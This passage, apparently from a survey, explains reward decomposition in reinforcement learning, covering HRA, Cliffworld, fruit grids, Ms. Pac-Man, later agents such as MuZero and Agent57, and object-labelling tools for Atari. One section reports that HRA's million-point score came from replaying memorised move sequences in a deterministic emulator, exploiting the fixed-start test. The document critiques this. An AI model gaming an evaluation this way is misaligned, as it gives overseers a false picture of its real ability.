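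They then compared neural versions of drQ, Sarsa and HRA in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure. In results averaged over five runs, drQ and Sarsa learned the optimal policy. HRA walked to the square directly below the treasure and pushed against the wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure earns 15 and ends the episode. With γ at 0.99, delaying that by one move lowers the treasure head's estimate by only 0.15, while the gold head's estimate still includes gold that the agent could collect if the episode continued. Neither estimate accounts for the agent making the same choice again on the next move.

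HRA also failed in Lunar Lander, where the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. It learned to crash because its heads for fuel, speed and tilt all gave higher values to ending the flight early. These tests used Q-learning heads, though, and van Seijen and colleagues got their own best results with a different kind of head.

The correct updates also have a price. To know what the whole agent will do next, the head for the east arm has to know whether the north fruit is still there. It can no longer get by with the agent's position and one fruit, so the 200 combinations grow back towards 64,000. If the designer keeps the small description anyway, the head has to guess the agent's next action from what little it sees, and Laroche and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies. (They never saw learning fail to settle in their own experiments.)

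### Scoring actions by what a random walker would earn

Van Seijen and colleagues found a way to keep the small heads and still have them add up. Each head estimates what its component would earn if the agent chose every later action at random. Its target becomes

R_k(s, a, s′) + γ × (the average of Q_k(s′, b) over all actions b)

The sum is now exact because all the heads evaluate the same fixed policy, and the expected sum of several rewards is the sum of their expected values. Any shared, fixed policy would make the sum exact, but a head can also predict the random one without information about any other object.

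At the junction, random-policy heads give the right order, though the values themselves are far too low.

| Action at the junction | Q-learning heads, summed | Random-policy heads, summed | True optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an arm | 2.358 | 0.744 | 1.878 |
| Push against the wall | 2.43 | 0.648 | 1.690 |

The agent goes into an arm, eats the fruit and carries on to the others.

An agent can act well using estimates of what a random walker would earn. A random walker is more likely to bump into a fruit that is near, so the values rise as the agent approaches one. The agent itself doesn't behave randomly, because it picks the action with the highest value on every move. Van Seijen and colleagues were surprised to find this target semi-consistent in many navigation tasks.

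However, such an agent is only guaranteed in theory to do at least as well as random play, and it is far too cautious near danger. Imagine a bridge one square long with water on both sides. Crossing earns 1, falling in earns −10, and either ends the episode. A careful agent crosses safely every time, but a random walker on the bridge is twice as likely to fall as to cross. With γ at 0.9 and nowhere else to go, stepping onto the bridge has a random-policy value of about −5.1 and staying on the bank has −3.5, so an agent that acts on these values stays on the bank. The same happens with avoidable enemies, and a designer using this kind of head may have to adjust the weight on danger before the agent will go near them.

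### The fruit-collection experiment

In the 10 × 10 grid, van Seijen and colleagues compared HRA with a deep Q-network (DQN), the standard single-value learner. An episode ended when the agent had eaten all five fruits or after 300 steps. Both methods used the same network, which had 110 inputs (100 for the agent's position and 10 for the fruit), a hidden layer of 250 units, 40 units arranged as ten heads with four actions each, and a final layer that added up the heads. The methods differed only in training, where DQN compared the four totals with a target based on the total reward, while HRA compared each head with a target based on its own component of the reward.

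HRA learned clearly better than DQN. It did best when its heads estimated values under a random policy, while DQN did best with its usual target of optimal values. The researchers then gave HRA more human knowledge in three steps.

| Version | What people added |
|---|---|
| HRA | A separate reward for each of the ten locations |
| HRA+1 | Each head sees only the agent's position and its own fruit |
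| HRA+2 | The above, and each head knows in which states it can earn nothing more |
| HRA+3 | The above, and each head learns how to reach its location even when no fruit is there |

These additions brought further large improvements. In HRA+3, each head trains on an invented reward for reaching its location. The agent uses a head's values if that location currently holds a fruit, and zeros otherwise. This way, the agent learns about all ten locations in every episode instead of only the five with fruit.

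The jump at HRA+2 is harder to attribute to knowledge alone, because part of it came from not needing deep learning. Once the heads no longer had to represent states with a value of zero, a single active input was enough to describe each remaining state. The researchers could then remove the hidden layer, which turned the network into a lookup table.

DQN, by contrast, performed worse when it was given the network structure of HRA+1, in which each head sees only one fruit. One likely reason is that its training target was still the true optimal values, which don't split by fruit. At the three-arm junction, the first fruit is worth 0.9, a second adds 0.59 and a third adds only 0.39, because the agent has to walk further for each. A network that adds one independent term per fruit cannot represent this. The human knowledge built into the network helped only when the training target was also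 split by fruit.

Although the networks were identical, HRA received ten labelled rewards on each move, while DQN received one number. All the training data also came from an agent that moved at random, so the results show how quickly each method learns values from such data, but not how well it would explore by itself.

Laroche and colleagues isolated the effect of the learning target's difficulty. They calculated exact values for 1,000 states of a 5 × 5 fruit grid and trained networks to reproduce them. Calculating the ordinary optimal value requires finding the best of 120 orders in which to collect five fruits, whereas the summed value of Q-learning heads requires only the distance to each fruit. Perfect networks would have behaved much better with the ordinary values, but with 1,000 examples, the networks trained on the summed values behaved better. Those that learned a separate output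 for each fruit improved faster still. So some of the benefit comes from the simpler target, even without separate heads. The advantage tended to collapse when γ was close to 1, which they attribute to attractors.

They also tested the different kinds of head in Pac-Boy, a maze game with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts that move at random. The agent gets +1 for eating a fruit and −10 for touching a ghost. The full game has about 10²⁸ states, but each fruit head needed only the agent's position and whether its fruit was still there.

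| Kind of head | γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 | Went to the centre and waited there until a ghost came close |
| Q-learning | 0.4 | Near-optimal, and slightly faster to train than any other |
| Random-policy | 0.9 | Better than DQN, but rarely ate all the fruit |
| Empathic | 0.9 | Near-optimal after about ten rounds of training |

The short-sighted heads need a clean reward to do well. At a γ of 0.4, a fruit ten steps away is worth 0.4⁹, or about 0.0003, compared with 0.39 at a γ of 0.9. When the researchers added random noise to each head's reward, the short-sighted agent could no longer detect distant fruit. The empathic heads outperformed it even when their noise had 100 times the variance.

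Van Seijen and colleagues later used random-policy heads in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. HRA scored above the human average, but they gave it considerably more help than before.

### Splits that nobody labelled

In all these experiments, a person decided that each fruit should have its own reward. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) trains a network to find the split instead. The network divides each state's reward among a fixed number of learned rewards. The training objective favours divisions in which a policy trained on one learned reward can obtain it without collecting the others.

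In a gridworld with several sources of reward, the network divided the reward sensibly. With two learned rewards, it separated one half of the grid from the other. With three, it assigned one to the top half and one to each bottom corner. With four, it assigned one to each corner. Some of the learned rewards became trivial early in training, which left fewer useful parts than the designer had specified.

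The method divides the reward by location, because two rewards are independent here when the agent must go to different corners to collect them. It did not need to know what the objects were, but someone still had to choose the number of parts, which determined whether two sources shared a reward. Splitting by corner can also create an attractor, since each head's values direct the agent to a different place. Learning the split avoids the labelling but does not make the heads easier to combine.

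### Other ways to combine the parts

The aggregator could let each head vote for an action instead of adding Q-values, but a vote doesn't reflect how much better one action is than another. Suppose left's Q-value is 0.1 higher than right's in each of two fruit heads, and right's is 10 higher than left's in a ghost head. A vote sends the agent left, into the ghost, while adding the Q-values sends it right. Russell and Zimdars likewise preferred subagents that report values over subagents that recommend actions.

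*Strategy Masking* (2025) keeps the sum but leaves out chosen components when the agent picks an action. Each component stands for a kind of behaviour, and a user can remove the agent's incentive for one of them during or after training. Removing it after training may not give the best policy for the remaining rewards. If the heads had learned the values of the agent's old behaviour, their reduced sum would still describe that behaviour. Acting on the reduced sum improves on the old policy for the remaining rewards, but only by one step, and finding the best policy may take more training.

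*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the discounted sum of rewards over time with other summaries, such as the largest reward, the smallest, or the average return relative to its variability. Using the largest reward suits a search for one excellent drug candidate, because the best result matters more than the total. These summaries would not combine easily with per-object heads whose outputs are added. If one fruit earns 1 on the first move and another earns 1 on the second, the largest reward on any move is 1, but two heads that each predict the largest reward from their own fruit would give a total of 2.

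Designers can also use the reward components without giving each its own network head. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) store the components of every reward in the replay buffer and recombine them with new weights, each between a quarter and four times the original. The agent always acts on the original reward, but half of its updates use an altered one, and the network receives the weights as an input. On 23 simulated control tasks with ten runs each, this improved final performance by around 10%. Telling the network which reward was in use mattered a great deal, but it made little difference whether the network received this as an input or had a separate head for each version of the reward.

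### Using the parts to explain or debug an agent

A single Q-value per action shows which action the agent prefers, but not why. With one head per reward component, a designer can compare two actions component by component. Juozapaitis and colleagues built their drQ method for this purpose, since the quality of the explanation depends on the quality of the heads.

Their shortest explanations list just enough advantages to justify a choice. Suppose that firing a lander's main engine beats doing nothing by 4 on speed, 3 on distance to the pad and 1 on tilt, but loses by 3 on fuel and 2 on leg contact. Speed and distance together outweigh the total disadvantage of 5, so the explanation lists those two and leaves out tilt. It also lists the smallest set of disadvantages that makes both advantages necessary, which here is fuel and leg contact.

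They found that the shaping rewards, such as those for slowing down and approaching the pad, governed nearly every decision of trained agents in Lunar Lander. The rewards for landing and crashing hardly mattered, even close to the ground. They treat this as a warning. It does call for a check, but it doesn't prove a fault, because an ideal potential would also guide nearly every decision.

The separate heads in HRA revealed a clearer error that a single total would have hidden. Some heads for penalties, whose rewards were never above zero, predicted large positive values. The researchers traced this to small positive values that Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, produced early in training. The heads then used these values in their own targets, and the error grew.

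MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied the idea to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for robots and other systems with continuous actions. One network chooses the actions and others estimate their values. Each head evaluates the policy that the whole agent follows, so the heads' estimates add up correctly. The simplest version still performed clearly worse than ordinary soft actor-critic.

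Part of the cause was another sum done in the wrong order, with the lower value chosen for each component before adding. Soft actor-critic trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating. Suppose one network gives two components values of 3 and 1, and the other gives 1 and 3. Both totals are 4, but taking the lower value for each component gives a total of 2, which is much too low. MacGlashan and colleagues instead took all the values from whichever network had the lower total. They also used a training method that keeps the heads' updates to the shared network from conflicting.

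With both changes, the decomposed agent slightly outperformed the ordinary one across eight environments, though its scores varied more. It did significantly better in one, a two-legged walker on an obstacle course. The researchers make no strong claim that splitting the reward speeds learning. The decomposed agent's heads see the whole state and predict the agent's real behaviour, so each head's problem is roughly as hard as the original. HRA's large gains, by contrast, came from heads that could ignore most of the state.

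MacGlashan and colleagues wanted a diagnostic tool. Their influence measure estimates how much the agent's preferred action would change if one reward component were removed. A component that adds 100 to the value of every action has a high value but no influence. For most of one run by the two-legged walker, the reward for moving forward had the most influence. The penalty for falling had the most when the agent was about to drop into a pit, and again when it got stuck. When stuck, the agent preferred standing still to risking a fall, which suggested to the researchers that it might need more exploration.

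These tools require someone to write down the components, and a language model can now do some of that. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the code of a reward function and had it rewrite the code to return each meaningful part of the reward separately. Other copies of the model checked and corrected code and turned the results into plain-language explanations. The agent controlled the water levels in four connected tanks. The split showed that it first brought one of two tanks towards its target level and only later attended to both.

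GPT-4.1 chose the right kind of explanation for about 97% of users' questions, but this figure doesn't measure how reliably it split the reward. Splitting it was also easy, because the designers had already written the reward as three separate penalties, one for each of the two target levels and one for sudden changes to the pumps.

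## Ms. Pac-Man: what the agent was told and what it scored

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding four ghosts. The player loses a life by touching a ghost. Power pellets briefly turn the ghosts blue, and the player can then eat them for extra points. Fruit appears twice per level, and eating the last pellet starts the next level. The game has four mazes.

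Microsoft, whose Maluuba laboratory developed HRA, writes on its research blog that Ms. Pac-Man is hard because it has up to about 10⁷⁷ possible situations, so an agent must generalise from a tiny sample of them. Microsoft rules out sparse rewards and hidden information as explanations, because points are plentiful and the player can see everything. HRA reduced the problem to many small ones, but only with a lot of human help.

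### What people supplied

The main text and appendix of the paper by van Seijen and colleagues describe the following inputs.

| Input | What people specified |
|---|---|
| Object positions | 11 grids of 40 × 40 cells: one for Ms. Pac-Man, one for each of the four ghosts, one for each of the four blue ghosts, one for the fruit and one for all the pellets |
| Orientation | Which of four directions Ms. Pac-Man is facing |
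| Mazes | A separate set of value functions for each of the four maps |
| Split of the reward | One component for every pellet, fruit, ghost and blue ghost |
| Object weights | 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for a blue ghost |
| Penalty | −1,000 for touching an ordinary ghost |
| Exploration | Two extra heads that encourage the agent to vary its moves |

HRA received ordinary and blue ghosts as different objects, with separate grids and opposite weights. This gave it the ghosts' positions and also told it which ones to avoid and which to chase. An agent that learns from the screen has to find out that the agent should chase a ghost once its colour changes to blue.

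The weights only roughly follow the game's points. A blue ghost is worth between 200 and 1,600 points, depending on how many the player has already eaten, and a fruit is worth from 100 for a cherry to 5,000 for a banana. In the main text, each weight equals the reward for eating the object, but the appendix lists only one weight per object type, so a banana counts the same as a cherry.

The penalty isn't part of the game's score, since losing a life deducts no points. Van Seijen and colleagues call it reward shaping, but it isn't a difference of potentials, so the 1999 theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

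### What the agent learned for itself

The agent began with no value functions and no heads for the pellets. As it wandered through a maze, it created a "general value function" for each new location it reached. This function estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how soon a random walker would reach that location from every position, direction and move. When the agent first found a pellet at a location, it also created a head for that pellet.

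Each maze has about 400 positions and 950 combinations of position and direction. The agent had close to 1,800 of these functions across the four mazes. Each was small enough to store in a lookup table, and together the tables had about 14 million entries. The learning rate was 1, so every update completely replaced the old estimate, which is workable in a maze whose walls never move.

To score a move, the agent takes each object on the screen, looks up the value function for the object's current location, and multiplies it by the object's weight. In the simplest version, the total is

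Q(s, a) = Σ (weight of object) × (value of move *a* for reaching the object's location)

Suppose a step left has a value of 0.5 for reaching a nearby pellet and 0.02 for reaching a distant ghost. The pellet adds 10 × 0.5, or 5, and the ghost subtracts 1,000 × 0.02, or 20. The step therefore scores −15 from these two objects.

Each value function describes a fixed place, and the head for a ghost switches to a different function whenever the ghost moves, so the agent learned nothing about how ghosts move. It learned to get around the mazes, and people told it what the objects were and which to approach.

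### Too much weight on the ghosts

The first version did badly because it kept repeating the same poor route. Van Seijen and colleagues added a head that gives every action a random value between 0 and 20 for the first 50 steps. They avoided the usual method of making occasional random moves throughout the game because such a move could put Ms. Pac-Man in danger.

The agent then improved quickly to about 10,000 points, but further training made it worse. The researchers looked at its games and found that it had trouble finishing levels. With only a few pellets left, the ghost heads outweighed the pellet heads. At the start of a level, roughly 150 pellets have a combined weight of at least 1,500, against 4,000 for the four ghosts, and by the last pellet the pellet weight has fallen to 10 while the ghost weight is still 4,000.

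The problem grew as the agent learned. The value functions presumably started near zero and filled in outwards from each location, so ghosts would have affected the agent's choices from further and further away.

To fix this, the researchers added up the outputs of the heads that score points, rescaled the result to between 0 and 1, and changed the weight on ghosts from −1,000 to −10. Suppose one pellet is left and a ghost is some distance away in the same direction. A step towards them has a value of 0.02 for the pellet and 0.03 for the ghost, and a step away has a value of 0.01 for the pellet and 0.02 for the ghost.

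| Step | Original total | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the pellet and the ghost | 0.2 − 30 = −29.8 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Away from both | 0.1 − 20 = −19.9 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |

The right-hand column assumes that rescaling divides both pellet totals by the larger one. With the original weights the agent retreats, and after the change it goes for the pellet. It still retreats from a nearby ghost. If the ghost's values were 0.5 for advancing and 0.2 for retreating, the rescaled totals would be −4 and −1.5.

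The object labels were correct throughout. The agent got stuck because of the weights, and someone had to study its games to find that out. The sum of random-policy heads is exact when all the weights stay fixed, but the rescaling used to repair the problem changes the balance between points and ghosts from one state to the next, so the total is no longer the value of any one policy.

A conference reviewer of the paper by van Seijen and colleagues asked how much such details mattered, and whether the penalty could have been 500 or 2,000. In the published appendix, the researchers say only that −1,000 proved a fair balance between gaining points and staying alive. They did test discount factors from 0.95 to 0.99, separately for points and ghosts, and every combination worked very well.

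Their last addition was a second exploration head, which favours moves the agent has seldom tried. It adds

κ · √(N^(1/4) / n(s, a))

where N is the total number of actions so far, n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken this action in this state, and κ is a constant. After 10,000 actions, a move that the agent has tried once gets a bonus of about 3.2κ, and one that it has tried ten times gets κ. This made learning faster.

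### Scores from fixed and random starts

The Atari emulator draws its random numbers from the same seed every time, so the same moves always produce the same game. Researchers use two tests to discourage agents from exploiting this. In one, the agent has to wait a random number of steps before it plays. Ms. Pac-Man opens with a pause longer than the longest wait, so every game still starts the same way. In the other, the agent takes over at a random point in a game that a person has played.

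Van Seijen and colleagues compared HRA with A3C, a standard method that trains one policy and one value function. They ran A3C once on ordinary screen images and once on object grids.

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 308 | 198 |
| A3C from pixels | 2,168 | 626 |
| A3C with object channels | 2,423 | 589 |
| Best earlier published scores (two different methods) | 6,673 | 2,251 |
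| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

HRA trained for 5,000 games, or about 150 million frames, which is roughly 700 hours of play at normal speed. A3C trained for 800 million frames, more than five times as many, and scored about a tenth as much as HRA.

HRA's score was only 6% lower from random starts than from the fixed start, so it evidently did not depend on memorising an opening. A3C's score fell by more than 70% in both versions.

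### What the comparison with A3C isolates

A3C, which learns a single value function, scored almost the same when it received object grids instead of screen images. Its fixed-start score rose by 255 points and its random-start score fell by 37. Van Seijen and colleagues conclude that detecting the objects was not the main obstacle. They argue that the optimal value function depends on so many objects at once that a network cannot represent it compactly.

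The result is informative, but it comes from one learning algorithm. The A3C version also received a simpler set of grids, with all the ordinary ghosts on one and all the blue ghosts on another, to help it generalise across ghosts. It received Ms. Pac-Man's orientation but, according to the paper's description, not the split reward, the object weights or the separate tables for each maze. The ghost penalty appears only in the account of HRA.

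The 23,000-point gap between HRA and A3C with object channels therefore reflects extra knowledge, lookup tables and a different way of exploring, as well as the split reward. Exploration was clearly essential, since HRA performed very poorly when it had neither of the extra heads. Every other combination of exploration and normalisation that the researchers tried reached more than 10,000 points in training.

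No experiment removed the labels or weights from HRA. For example, testing it with two ghost labels swapped for fruit, or with equal weights on everything edible, would have shown how much the score depended on each kind of information. In the fruit-collection task, van Seijen and colleagues had added human knowledge one piece at a time, which made its effects much easier to see.

One reviewer pointed out that a person has to designate which groups of pixels matter. Another doubted that the Ms. Pac-Man scores had anything to do with splitting the reward, and suspected that they came from a trick for memorising moves. The 25,304 points didn't come from that trick, because the researchers switched on the memory only in a separate experiment, but the reviewer's wider complaint about task-specific design still stands.

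### How the agent reached 999,990 points

In that separate experiment, HRA reached 999,990 points in fewer than 3,000 games. This is the highest score the game can show, because the counter returns to zero at a million. The highest human score that van Seijen and colleagues found was 266,330.

The researchers had added an "executive-memory head", which recorded the whole sequence of moves whenever the agent cleared a level without losing a life. The next time the agent reached that level, the head gave each recorded move such a high value that the agent always chose it. Because the game had a fixed start and the emulator was deterministic, the same moves cleared the level again and left the agent in the same position at the start of the next one.

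This makes a long game far easier. Suppose an agent has a one-in-five chance of getting through each level unharmed. Its chance of clearing ten levels in a row is about one in ten million. If it can replay every level it has already cleared, it needs an average of five attempts per level, or about 50 in all.

The agent still had to find each successful sequence, and it found them faster as it learned the mazes, even though later levels are harder. But the replay would fail as soon as a ghost moved differently. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that the method exploits a weakness of the fixed-start test and does not generalise. A reviewer called the memory head a hack and thought any agent could eventually beat the game with it.

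Microsoft was less careful in its public announcement. It said the system had learned to play the game "perfectly" and credited more than 150 cooperating agents, without mentioning the recorded moves. It also quoted Steve Golson, one of the arcade game's creators, who explained that they had deliberately made Ms. Pac-Man less predictable than Pac-Man, but the emulator's fixed seed had removed that unpredictability.

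### Later agents without object channels

General agents have since scored far more than HRA's 25,304 without anyone labelling the objects. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns to predict rewards, values and good moves, and searches through possible futures before it acts. Its input was the last 32 colour frames and the actions that went with them. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot et al., 2020) introduced an agent that adds a curiosity bonus to the game's reward and adjusts how much it explores. It used the same settings for all 57 games in the standard Atari set.

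The table also includes Ape-X and R2D2, two earlier general agents whose results Schrittwieser and colleagues list.

| Agent | Training frames | Main reported score | Score from human starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 150 million | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Ape-X | 22.8 billion | 11,255 | 6,135 |
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 42,282 | not listed |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 243,401 | 230,650 |
| Agent57 | at least 78 billion | 63,994 | not listed |

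MuZero and HRA were tested in the same two ways, so their scores are fairly comparable. MuZero scored almost ten times as much in each test. Its score was only 5% lower from human starts, which suggests that it wasn't replaying a memorised game either. However, MuZero trained without "sticky actions", a setting in which the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous move. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) reports that a later version trained and tested with sticky actions had essentially the same average scores across games.

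MuZero's games were limited to 30 minutes. HRA's training games lasted about eight minutes on average, so a similar limit would probably have made little difference to it.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues used a more generous measure for Agent57. They averaged the scores of six training runs and reported the highest value that average reached during training.

Comparisons with people depend on which human score is used. Schrittwieser and colleagues use a human score of 6,952 for the fixed start, while van Seijen and colleagues use 15,693. On the usual scale, where random play is 0 and human play is 1, MuZero scores about 37 with the lower figure and about 16 with the higher one. HRA beats both human scores.

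These results weaken the idea that an agent can't learn to play Ms. Pac-Man well with a single value function. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with ordinary Q-learning, removed the search and kept the network the same size. This version matched R2D2's final score, which was well above HRA's, but scored much lower than the full MuZero. However, van Seijen and colleagues were mainly concerned with learning efficiently, and MuZero used about 130 times as many frames as HRA. MuZero's success shows that an agent can do without object labels if it has enough experience, but it doesn't show how much experience the labels save.

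Scores from Alien, another Atari maze game, suggest that the saving in training frames may have shrunk. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored about 3,100 points in Alien after a billion frames, less than half the human score of 7,128 that Schrittwieser and colleagues use, and needed 90 billion frames to reach about 253,000. A later general agent, MEME, scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, not many more frames than HRA used for Ms. Pac-Man. Because Alien is a different game, these scores can't show how MEME would compare with HRA on the same task.

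Agent57 also kept a form of reward decomposition. One network estimates the value of the game's reward and another estimates the value of the curiosity bonus. The agent multiplies the second estimate by a weight and adds it to the first. Both networks learn to evaluate the policy that is best for the weighted total, much like the heads in drQ.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the split in an empty room with one coin, where taking the coin ended the episode. The agent should go straight to the coin to maximise the game's reward, but visit every other square first if the curiosity bonus is large. A single network had difficulty learning both behaviours as the bonus grew, and separate networks did much better. On ten difficult Atari games, removing the split lowered Agent57's performance by more than 20%. The split needed no object labels, because the program computed the curiosity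 bonus itself and received the game's reward separately.

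## Who labels the objects, and at what cost

An Atari emulator gives an agent a picture and a score but doesn't identify objects such as ghosts and pellets. The object grids that HRA used for Ms. Pac-Man therefore took extra work to make, and they covered only that game. Other researchers have since produced object lists for dozens of Atari games, using hand-written rules or the console's memory.

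### Detectors written for one game

In 2016, Kulkarni and colleagues built an object detector for Montezuma's Revenge. Their agent, h-DQN (a hierarchical deep Q-network), has two levels. The upper level picks one of the detected objects to reach, such as a key or a ladder, and the lower level learns the moves that get there, earning a separate bonus when it arrives. This gave the agent goals to pursue long before it scored any points.

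Someone has to rewrite the list of subgoals for each game. Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, found no public code for h-DQN, so they wrote their own version to compare with their method. They gave it 8 subgoals in Seaquest, 6 in Kangaroo and 10 in Donkey Kong. Its best scores during training were 112, 322 and 434. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that learned from the screen with no subgoals, averaged 3,247, 14,592 and 4,536. Researchers rarely tune a rebuilt rival method as carefully as the original, so these scores are better evidence of how hard it is to move h-DQN to new games than of how good the idea behind it is.

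Hand-written rules can cover more games if they are simple. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) presents software that runs Atari games and lists the category, position, size and colour of every object. One of its two methods finds objects by their fixed colours. Atari programmers had so little memory that they drew most objects in a few preset colours, so a person can write down each object's colour and the part of the screen where it appears. In Pong, the opponent's paddle and the score are the same orange, but the rule can tell them apart because only the paddle stays between the white lines.

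These rules cover 46 games. They detect only what is visible, so they miss a ghost that has blinked off or an object hidden behind another. People also had to decide what counts as an object. OCAtari includes small things the player can interact with and treats the walls in Pong and the maze in Ms. Pac-Man as background. An agent can easily learn where Pong's walls are, but Delfosse and colleagues warn that it may struggle to learn a maze missing from its input.

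### Reading positions from memory

The Atari console has 128 bytes of working memory, and the emulator lets other programs read them. If one byte holds the player's horizontal position, a program can get the position from that byte without analyzing the screen image.

*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) introduced AtariARI, which labels each frame automatically by reading the game's memory. To work out which bytes held which facts, the team started with disassemblies (machine code turned back into readable instructions) that hobbyists had commented, and then checked the results. They found 308 variables in 22 games, an average of 14 per game.

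Ms. Pac-Man has 17 of these variables. Two give the player's position, ten give the positions of other things such as ghosts, two track the score and lives, and three cover the rest, including the direction the player is facing. These would not have been enough for HRA, which also needed a record of which of the roughly 150 pellets were left, because the last three variables are one byte each and too small to hold it.

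The second method in OCAtari also reads memory, but its developers found the relevant bytes by experiment. They had people or programs play each game while the colour rules tracked the objects, and looked for bytes that changed with an object's position. They also changed bytes one at a time to see what moved on the screen. If the ball moves from column 40 to 48 while one byte goes from 42 to 50, that byte probably stores the ball's column plus 2, and the program has to subtract 2.

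Many positions are harder to read from memory. In Kangaroo, the memory stores the player's height as a category, and in River Raid a program must calculate some positions from a grid point and an offset. AtariARI leaves such values as they are. According to OCAtari, AtariARI gives all the information needed to play in only 16 of the 22 games it covers.

| Method | Games | Main human work | Check on accuracy |
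|---|---|---|---|
| AtariARI | 22 | Find variables in annotated machine code | The researchers verified the variables |
| OCAtari, colour rules | 46 | Write colours and screen regions for each object | Serves as the reference for the memory method |
| OCAtari, memory | 44 | Match bytes to objects and write code to convert them | 94% agreement with the colour rules on seven games |

The 94% is an F1 score, which combines the share of reported objects that are right with the share of real objects that the method finds. An object counted as found if the two methods' estimates of its centre were within 5 pixels of each other. The colour rules are not an independent check, since the same team wrote both methods and used one to build the other. If both missed the same object, the score wouldn't drop. The score can also be too low, because the memory method is penalised for correctly listing a ghost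 that has blinked off.

The memory method is about 50 times as fast as the colour rules, which matters when an agent trains on millions of frames. The human time needed is harder to establish. Anand and colleagues don't say how many hours they worked when they describe making their labels, and the main text of the OCAtari paper doesn't report hours either.

### Why the work starts again with each game

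Labels made for one game don't transfer to another. The byte that stores the ball's position in Pong may store the time or the number of lives in another game, and an orange rectangle may be a paddle in one game and a brick in the next. The tools for making the labels are partly reusable. OCAtari releases the scripts that match bytes to objects, and suggests that people could adapt them to other simulators.

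That approach works well on the Atari because a person can try all 128 bytes of its memory. A modern game may use billions of bytes, and an object's address can change each time the game starts. When a robot looks at a kitchen table, there is no memory it can read to find the position of the cup.

The alternative is to train a network to find objects from labelled pictures. Anand and colleagues did something similar to get an upper limit for their own method, training a network for each game on 35,000 frames with labels from AtariARI. The average F1 score was 0.95 in Bowling and 0.94 in Breakout, but only 0.52 in Asteroids, which has many moving rocks. The test was strict because the network had to pick the exact value out of 256, so a position wrong by one pixel counted as an error.

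AtariARI produced the object labels without anyone labeling frames by hand. At ten seconds per frame, a person would need about 97 hours to label 35,000 frames for one game. A detector that only has to find rough positions might need fewer labeled frames, but each new game would still need its own set.

### Object models that need more than positions

An agent can't tell from a list of positions what happens when two things touch. Diuk, Cohen and Littman addressed this in 2008 with object-oriented Markov decision processes, in which every object belongs to a class, such as "door", and has attributes, such as position. The agent learns rules about relations between classes.

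In the corridor with the key and the door, one rule might be "If the agent steps right while a door is directly to its right and it has no key, it stays where it is." This rule would stay the same if the corridor grew from 6 squares to 60, while a table of Q-values would need ten times as many entries. But to learn the rule, the agent must already have the class "door", the attribute "has key" and the relation "directly to the right", along with a program that reports all three on every move.

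Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, took the idea much further with EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent. EMPA receives a symbolic description of the game and works out its rules. It considers possible sets of rules θ and scores each by how well it explains what has happened so far:

p(θ | states, actions) ∝ p(states | θ, actions) · p(θ)

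The last term, p(θ), is the same for every set of rules, so EMPA starts by treating them all as equally likely. A game with ten classes of object has more than 10³⁷ possible descriptions.

EMPA explores by planning contact between classes of objects that it hasn't yet observed touching. This is efficient because EMPA assumes that all objects in a class behave alike. With nine classes besides the player, the player has only nine kinds of object to touch, even if the screen holds hundreds of objects. EMPA then simulates possible moves using the most probable rules and searches for a sequence that wins.

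Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 small games and compared it with 300 people. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so players couldn't guess what it was from its looks. Learning efficiency was the share of levels completed multiplied by the number completed per step. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human figure in 79 games. A version of deep Q-learning was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games.

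This result depended partly on how EMPA explored. With mostly random exploration in place of the planned contacts, EMPA failed to win a single level in many games, although it still received the full object descriptions.

#### What EMPA did not have to learn

People had carefully limited what the 10³⁷ descriptions could contain. The paper lists 14 things that can happen when two objects meet, such as one destroying, pulling or teleporting the other. Objects affect each other only by touching, and the same kind of contact always has the same effect. A game ends when the number of objects of some class reaches zero. EMPA therefore never has to test whether a player wins by reaching 500 points or arranging blocks in a row.

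According to one critic of the paper, EMPA's built-in knowledge also specified which object was the player, whether the player could shoot, which objects were walls or the player's bullets, and that picking up resources was good. It also included the physics of bullets, so the agent didn't need to plan for the time a shot takes to land. The critic concluded that the method was tuned to its own set of games and would not scale, because the number of possible rule sets grows too quickly.

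The charge of tuning is a little overstated, because 17 of the 27 games from which the researchers made their 90 came from an existing competition. But the researchers wrote the other ten, and EMPA describes games with part of the same language that the competition's games are written in. The games therefore fit the agent's assumptions closely, and results on them cannot show how it would cope with games that don't.

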